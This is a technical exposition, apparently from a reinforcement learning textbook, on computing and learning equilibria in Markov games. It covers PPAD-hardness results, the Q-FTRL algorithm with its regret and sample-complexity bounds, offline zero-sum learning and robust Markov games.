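Discounted games are harder to solve with stationary policies because there is no last step to start from. The best choice in a state depends on future values, which depend on what the players do when they return to that state. Value iteration resolves this circularity in MDPs and zero-sum games because it is a contraction, but it is not a contraction in general-sum games.

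Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that computing a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard in discounted games, even with two players who take turns, a constant discount factor and a constant error. In a turn-based game, only one player acts in each state, so the players' actions there cannot be correlated and every stationary CCE amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

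Their unconditional theorem concerns policies that are approximate equilibria from every starting state. For policies that only need to be approximate equilibria on average over a random starting state, they assumed the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. Under this conjecture, certain problems in PPAD remain hard even if a solution may violate a small constant fraction of the constraints. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". If the proof is correct, the second hardness result no longer depends on an assumption.

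Coordination does not make the problem easier in general. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that computing a stationary CCE remains PPAD-hard when both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions. In such games, a CCE need not amount to a Nash equilibrium. The problem is easy if the player who controls the transitions does not affect the rewards.

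| Target | Finite horizon | Discounted, stationary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, two-player zero-sum | Polynomial time | Polynomial time for a fixed discount factor |
| Nash equilibrium, turn-based general-sum | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard |
| Nash equilibrium, simultaneous-move general-sum | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| CCE, general-sum | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard |

In the table, an approximate equilibrium counts as a solution, and "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the reward and transition tables, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Exact equilibria can be impossible to write down as fractions. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) gives three-player discounted turn-based games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities, whereas two-player games of this kind always have a rational one if the game's parameters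 are rational.

In a discounted game, the planner can avoid the hardness of computing a stationary CCE by letting the policy depend on the step. It plans backwards from a distant step, after which the players may do anything. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards after step 66 add up to less than 0.01, so a policy with 66 sets of recommendations, one per step, loses almost nothing.

The learner can draw separate samples for each of the 66 steps and apply the finite-horizon theorem. For ε = 1, this takes about 66⁴, or 19 million, samples per state and joint action, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the learner uses the same samples for every step, the later values are no longer independent of them, but the row-by-row bound still applies and gives about 10,000S, where S is the number of states. This is less than 19 million when S is below about 1,900.

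## Adaptive sampling to avoid the product of the action counts

To choose among its own actions, a player needs only the average value of each one, given how the other players choose theirs. With ten players who have ten actions each, there are 100 such averages per state, compared with ten billion joint actions. To estimate one of these averages, the learner can draw the other players' actions from their policies and query the simulator at the resulting joint action. The accuracy depends on the number of draws, not on the number of joint actions available to the other players.

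The other players are also learning, so their policies keep changing. Online learning methods handle this by keeping regret small. Suppose the players repeat a one-shot game for K rounds. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by always taking the best single action against the policies the others used. Suppose a mediator then picks one of the K rounds at random, and each player draws its action from its own policy in that round. A player who ignores the mediator and always takes the same action gains at most its regret. So if no player's regret exceeds ε, the mediator's policy is an ε-CCE.

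### Q-FTRL step by step

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in an algorithm called Q-FTRL, for games with a fixed number of steps H. Q-FTRL works backwards from the last step and finishes K rounds of learning at step h before moving to step h − 1. During the rounds at step h, the value estimates V̂_i for step h + 1 are fixed for every player i, so the players face a separate one-shot game in each state. Round k has three parts.

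1. For every player i, state s and own action a_i, the learner draws the others' actions from their current policies and queries the simulator once. The reward plus V̂_i at the sampled next state is a one-sample estimate q of the action's value.
2. The learner updates each player's running estimate, Q ← (1 − α_k)Q + α_k q, with step size α_k = c log K/(k − 1 + c log K), where c is a constant of at least 24.
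3. Each player updates its policy from its new Q by follow-the-regularized-leader.

A simpler rule, follow-the-leader, always takes the action with the highest average so far, but an opponent can exploit it. Suppose the opponent hides a coin in one hand and the player earns 1 for guessing correctly. An opponent who can predict each guess will hide the coin in the other hand every time. The player then earns nothing, although always guessing the same hand would have earned about ½ per round.

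Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) adds a reward for randomizing. It chooses the probabilities μ that maximize

Σ μ(a) Q(a) + (1/η) × (entropy of μ),

and the solution makes μ(a) proportional to e^(ηQ(a)). In Q-FTRL, η is √(log K/(α_k H)), which grows from round to round. With a million rounds, H = 10 and c = 24, an action whose estimate is 0.1 higher than another's is 1.12 times as likely after the first round and about 640 times as likely at the end.

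Recent rounds get more weight in Q because the other players' early policies are a poor guide to their later ones. In the same example, the weight falls by a factor of e about every 3,000 rounds, counting back from the last round. The million rounds therefore reduce noise only about as much as 6,000 equally weighted rounds would.

After the last round, the learner estimates each player's value as the weighted average of what that player's policies earned, adds a bonus, and caps the result at H − h + 1, the most the player can still earn. It then moves to the previous step. The players never need to see each other's actions during learning, and the learner combines their policies only at the end.

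### A bonus based on variance

The bonus keeps the value estimates optimistic. With high probability, V̂_i is at least as large as the most that player i could earn in the sampled game by deviating, which the proof needs in order to bound the gain from deviating at earlier steps. Up to a constant, the bonus is

√(log³(KS ΣA_i/δ)/(KH)) × (v + H),

where v is the weighted average, over rounds, of the variance of q across the player's own actions when it follows its current policy.

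Earlier regret bounds for FTRL typically contained H², the square of the largest possible value. With these bounds, the regret would be about H/√K at each step and H²/√K over the whole game, so the learner would need about H⁴/ε² rounds. Li and colleagues proved a bound that contains variances instead, which suggests a regret of about √(v/K) per step. Since √(vH) is at most (v + H)/2, this is no more than (v + H)/√(KH), the form of the bonus.

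This form is linear in the variance, so the variances can be added over the steps. As in the single-agent case, they add up to order H², and so do the H terms. The total error is about H²/√(KH) = H^1.5/√K, so H³/ε² rounds are enough for an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors.

### When the sum beats the product

The 2022 paper has one theorem for each kind of equilibrium. With probability at least 1 − δ, Q-FTRL finds an ε-NE of a two-player zero-sum game if K is at least a constant times

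H³ log⁴(KS(A + B)/δ)/ε²,

and an ε-CCE of a general-sum game under the same condition with ΣA_i in place of A + B. Both theorems cover every ε up to H. Each round takes S ΣA_i samples at each of the H steps, so the totals are of order H⁴S(A + B)/ε² and H⁴S ΣA_i/ε², up to logarithms.

The fourth power of the logarithm makes a large difference in small games. The table compares Q-FTRL with the plug-in method for ten actions per player, 100 states, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. The figures come from solving the conditions in the two theorems for K and n, with the theorems' unspecified constants set to 1.

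| Players | Plug-in, no logarithm | Q-FTRL, no logarithm | Plug-in, with logarithm | Q-FTRL, with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 million | 20 million | 2.6 billion | 24 trillion |
| 5 | 100 billion | 50 million | 3.3 trillion | 68 trillion |
| 7 | 10 trillion | 70 million | 380 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 10 | 10 quadrillion | 100 million | 450 quadrillion | 150 trillion |

With the logarithms included, the guarantee for Q-FTRL is better only with seven or more players. Much of the logarithmic factor may come from the proof, as it did for the plug-in method with one agent, so Q-FTRL does not necessarily perform worse with fewer players.

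Any method needs at least on the order of H⁴S max A_i/ε² samples on some game, where max A_i is the largest action count of any player. Q-FTRL is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors for a fixed number of players, but with m players its sample count can exceed the lower bound by a factor of up to m. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is tight, citing as evidence V-learning, an earlier method for learners without a simulator, whose sample count grows with max A_i instead of the sum of the action counts. In V-learning, every player learns from the same joint action, while Q-FTRL draws separate samples for each player.

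V-learning, however, needs about H⁶S max A_i/ε² samples, which is H² times the lower bound. In zero-sum games, other methods that work without a simulator reduce the dependence on H to H⁴, but their sample counts grow with the product AB. They include the model-free algorithm of Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, and a version that stores only about SABH numbers, from Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

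### Why averaging gives a Nash equilibrium only in zero-sum games

For a general-sum game, Q-FTRL returns a coordinated policy. At each step, a shared random number selects one of the K rounds, with recent rounds more likely, and every player then draws its own action from its policy in that round. The policy is Markov, so it depends only on the current state and step. V-learning's policy also depends on the history of play. Q-FTRL avoids this dependence because the simulator lets it finish learning step h + 1 before starting step h.

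In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can average its own policies over the rounds and play the average independently, without the shared random number. Let v be the maximizer's value under the coordinated policy. If that policy is an ε-CCE, the maximizer can earn at most v + ε against the minimizer's average policy, and the maximizer's average policy earns at least v − ε against any minimizer policy. When both players use their average policies independently, the value lies between these bounds, so neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating. Running the algorithm with ε/2 therefore gives an ε-NE.

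The argument fails in general-sum games, because a limit on one player's gains does not bound the other player's value. Suppose the two drivers at the junction learn to take turns, so that driver 1 goes and driver 2 stops in half of the rounds, and they swap in the other half. The coordinated policy works like the traffic light, and each driver earns 0.7 per step. If the drivers instead average their own policies and act independently, each goes half the time. They crash on a quarter of the steps and earn 0.45 each, and either could earn 0.5 by always going.

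### What the learner gives up

Unlike the plug-in method, Q-FTRL cannot simply reuse its samples when the rewards change. It mostly samples joint actions that are likely under the players' current policies, and these policies depend on the rewards. Under new rewards, the equilibrium may rely on joint actions that Q-FTRL rarely sampled. The lower bound for reward-agnostic sampling shows that this trade-off is unavoidable, since learning from samples collected without knowing the rewards requires a number of samples on the order of the product AB.

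Q-FTRL also samples adaptively. It fixes the number of queries for each player's own actions in advance, but the other players' actions in those queries depend on earlier answers. Its KH rounds must therefore run one after another, whereas the plug-in method can draw all its samples in parallel.

### Estimating a model from the right samples

A learner can also avoid the product of the action counts while estimating a model, if its samples come from the right joint actions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) studies a learner that cannot choose its samples. The learner receives N recorded transitions from a discounted game, each an independent draw from a fixed distribution over states and joint actions.

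Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting, as in the plug-in method, and then runs Shapley's value iteration twice. The first run subtracts a penalty from the value of each joint action, and the second adds it. The penalty is larger for joint actions with few samples or a high estimated variance. The maximizer takes its policy from the first run and the minimizer from the second. The algorithm assigns a joint action missing from the data a value of 0 in the first run and H_γ in the second, so neither player relies on it.

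For γ of at least ½ and every ε up to H_γ, both policies are ε-optimal on average over a given distribution of starting states if N is at least a constant times

C S(A + B) H_γ³ log(N/δ)/ε².

The coverage coefficient C measures how well the data cover the joint actions that can occur when one player follows an equilibrium policy and the other follows any policy. Let d be the discounted frequency of a state and joint action under such a pair of policies. Then C is the largest possible ratio of min{d, 1/(S(A + B))} to the frequency of that state and joint action in the data. The data must cover more than equilibrium play because the learner also needs to estimate what each player could gain by deviating.

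Suppose each player has 100 actions and the equilibrium policies are deterministic. If at least one player keeps to the equilibrium, only 199 of the 10,000 joint actions in each state can occur. If the data are spread evenly over these 199, C is just below 1. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the rate is 200,000 samples per state, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with ten million for the plug-in method. In this example, the product of the action counts comes from sampling every joint action rather than from estimating a model.

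However, if the data are spread evenly over all joint actions, the coefficient C can be as large as AB/(A + B), which makes the bound SAB H_γ³/ε² again. In rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses every action, C is at least 1.5 for any data, so C(A + B) is at least 9, the number of joint actions. Q-FTRL avoids the product even in such games because it averages over the opponent's actions instead of estimating each joint action separately.

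If a learner with a simulator samples all joint actions evenly, applying the theorem to each starting state with failure probability δ/S gives an ε-optimal policy for both players from every state, with about SAB H_γ³/ε² samples in total. The paper does not state this result. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' 2020 guarantee at this rate, it covers every ε up to H_γ and needs no smooth planner. It applies to planning with penalties, not to the plain plug-in method.

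Yan and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors, for γ of at least ⅔ and ε up to order H_γ/log(A + B).

### Discounted games and correlated equilibria

As with the plug-in method, Q-FTRL's finite-horizon theorems can handle a discounted game if it is cut off after finitely many steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cutoff of H_γ log(2H_γ/ε) steps, which omits at most ε/2 in value. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 30 steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Q-FTRL needs about (30⁴/0.5²) · S(A + B), or 3.2 million · S(A + B), samples to find a ½-NE of the 30-step game. The plug-in rate for the discounted game is 1,000 · SAB, which is larger only if both players have thousands of actions. A direct analysis of Q-FTRL could give a much better bound, because this argument ignores the discounting before the cutoff and uses separate samples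 for each step.

The resulting policy depends on the step and draws a new round at every step. Simpler coordinated policies can be much harder to find. One example is a *sparse* CCE, which mixes only a limited number of policies in which the players act independently. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) gives algorithms that find sparse CCEs in discounted games with quasi-polynomial (slightly more than polynomial) time and samples. It also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can find them to every inverse-polynomial accuracy if End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time.

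To learn a correlated equilibrium, the learner has to control swap regret rather than just ordinary regret, because a player who has seen its recommendation can respond differently to each one. Swap regret is the most a player could have gained by choosing a replacement for each action and using it every time it played that action. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) controls swap regret by running a separate copy of its learning rule for each action and combining their recommendations. Its guarantee for CCEs, without a simulator, is an error of about √(S max A_i H⁵/K) after K episodes, which depends only on the largest action count rather than the product. In 2022, Li and colleagues left open how to reach the best power of the horizon for correlated equilibria without a worse dependence on the action counts.

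### Robust games

A simulator may differ from the environment where the players will use their policies. In a robust Markov game, each player therefore evaluates a policy by its worst-case value over a set of transition probabilities around the simulator's. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended Q-FTRL to contamination sets, in which an adversary chooses the next state with probability R at every step. The worst-case average of the next value is

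(1 − R) PV + R min V.

This is linear in P, so one sampled next state still gives an unbiased estimate. The algorithm finds a robust ε-CCE with about H³S ΣA_i min{H, 1/R}/ε² samples, for every ε up to H. For H = 100 and R = 0.1, that is a tenth as many as without contamination. It needs fewer samples because the adversary can send the players to the worst state from anywhere, which limits the difference in value between states to about 1/R.

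This linearity does not hold for other sets. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) considers an adversary who can move up to a fraction ρ of the probability in each row to other states. Suppose two states have values 0 and 1, ρ is ½, and the other players are equally likely to choose an action that leads to the first state or one that leads to the second. The worst-case values of the two rows are 0 and ½, which average to ¼. Averaging the rows first and then applying the adversary gives 0 instead of the correct ¼.

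A single next state can no longer give an unbiased estimate of the worst-case value, so in each round Wang draws a batch of next states for one joint action and computes the worst-case value from their observed frequencies. The error of this small plug-in estimate does not depend on the number of states, and all players learn from the same batch. The November 2026 theorem gives a robust ε-CCE with about S max A_i H⁵D⁴/ε⁴ samples, where D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ if all players face the same ρ. The bound grows as 1/ε⁴ because the number of rounds and the batch size each grow as 1/ε².

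An earlier method that samples every joint action needs about SH³D A₁⋯A_m/ε² samples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, if each player has ten actions, H = D = 10 and ε = 1, the new bound equals this one with six players and is smaller with seven or more.
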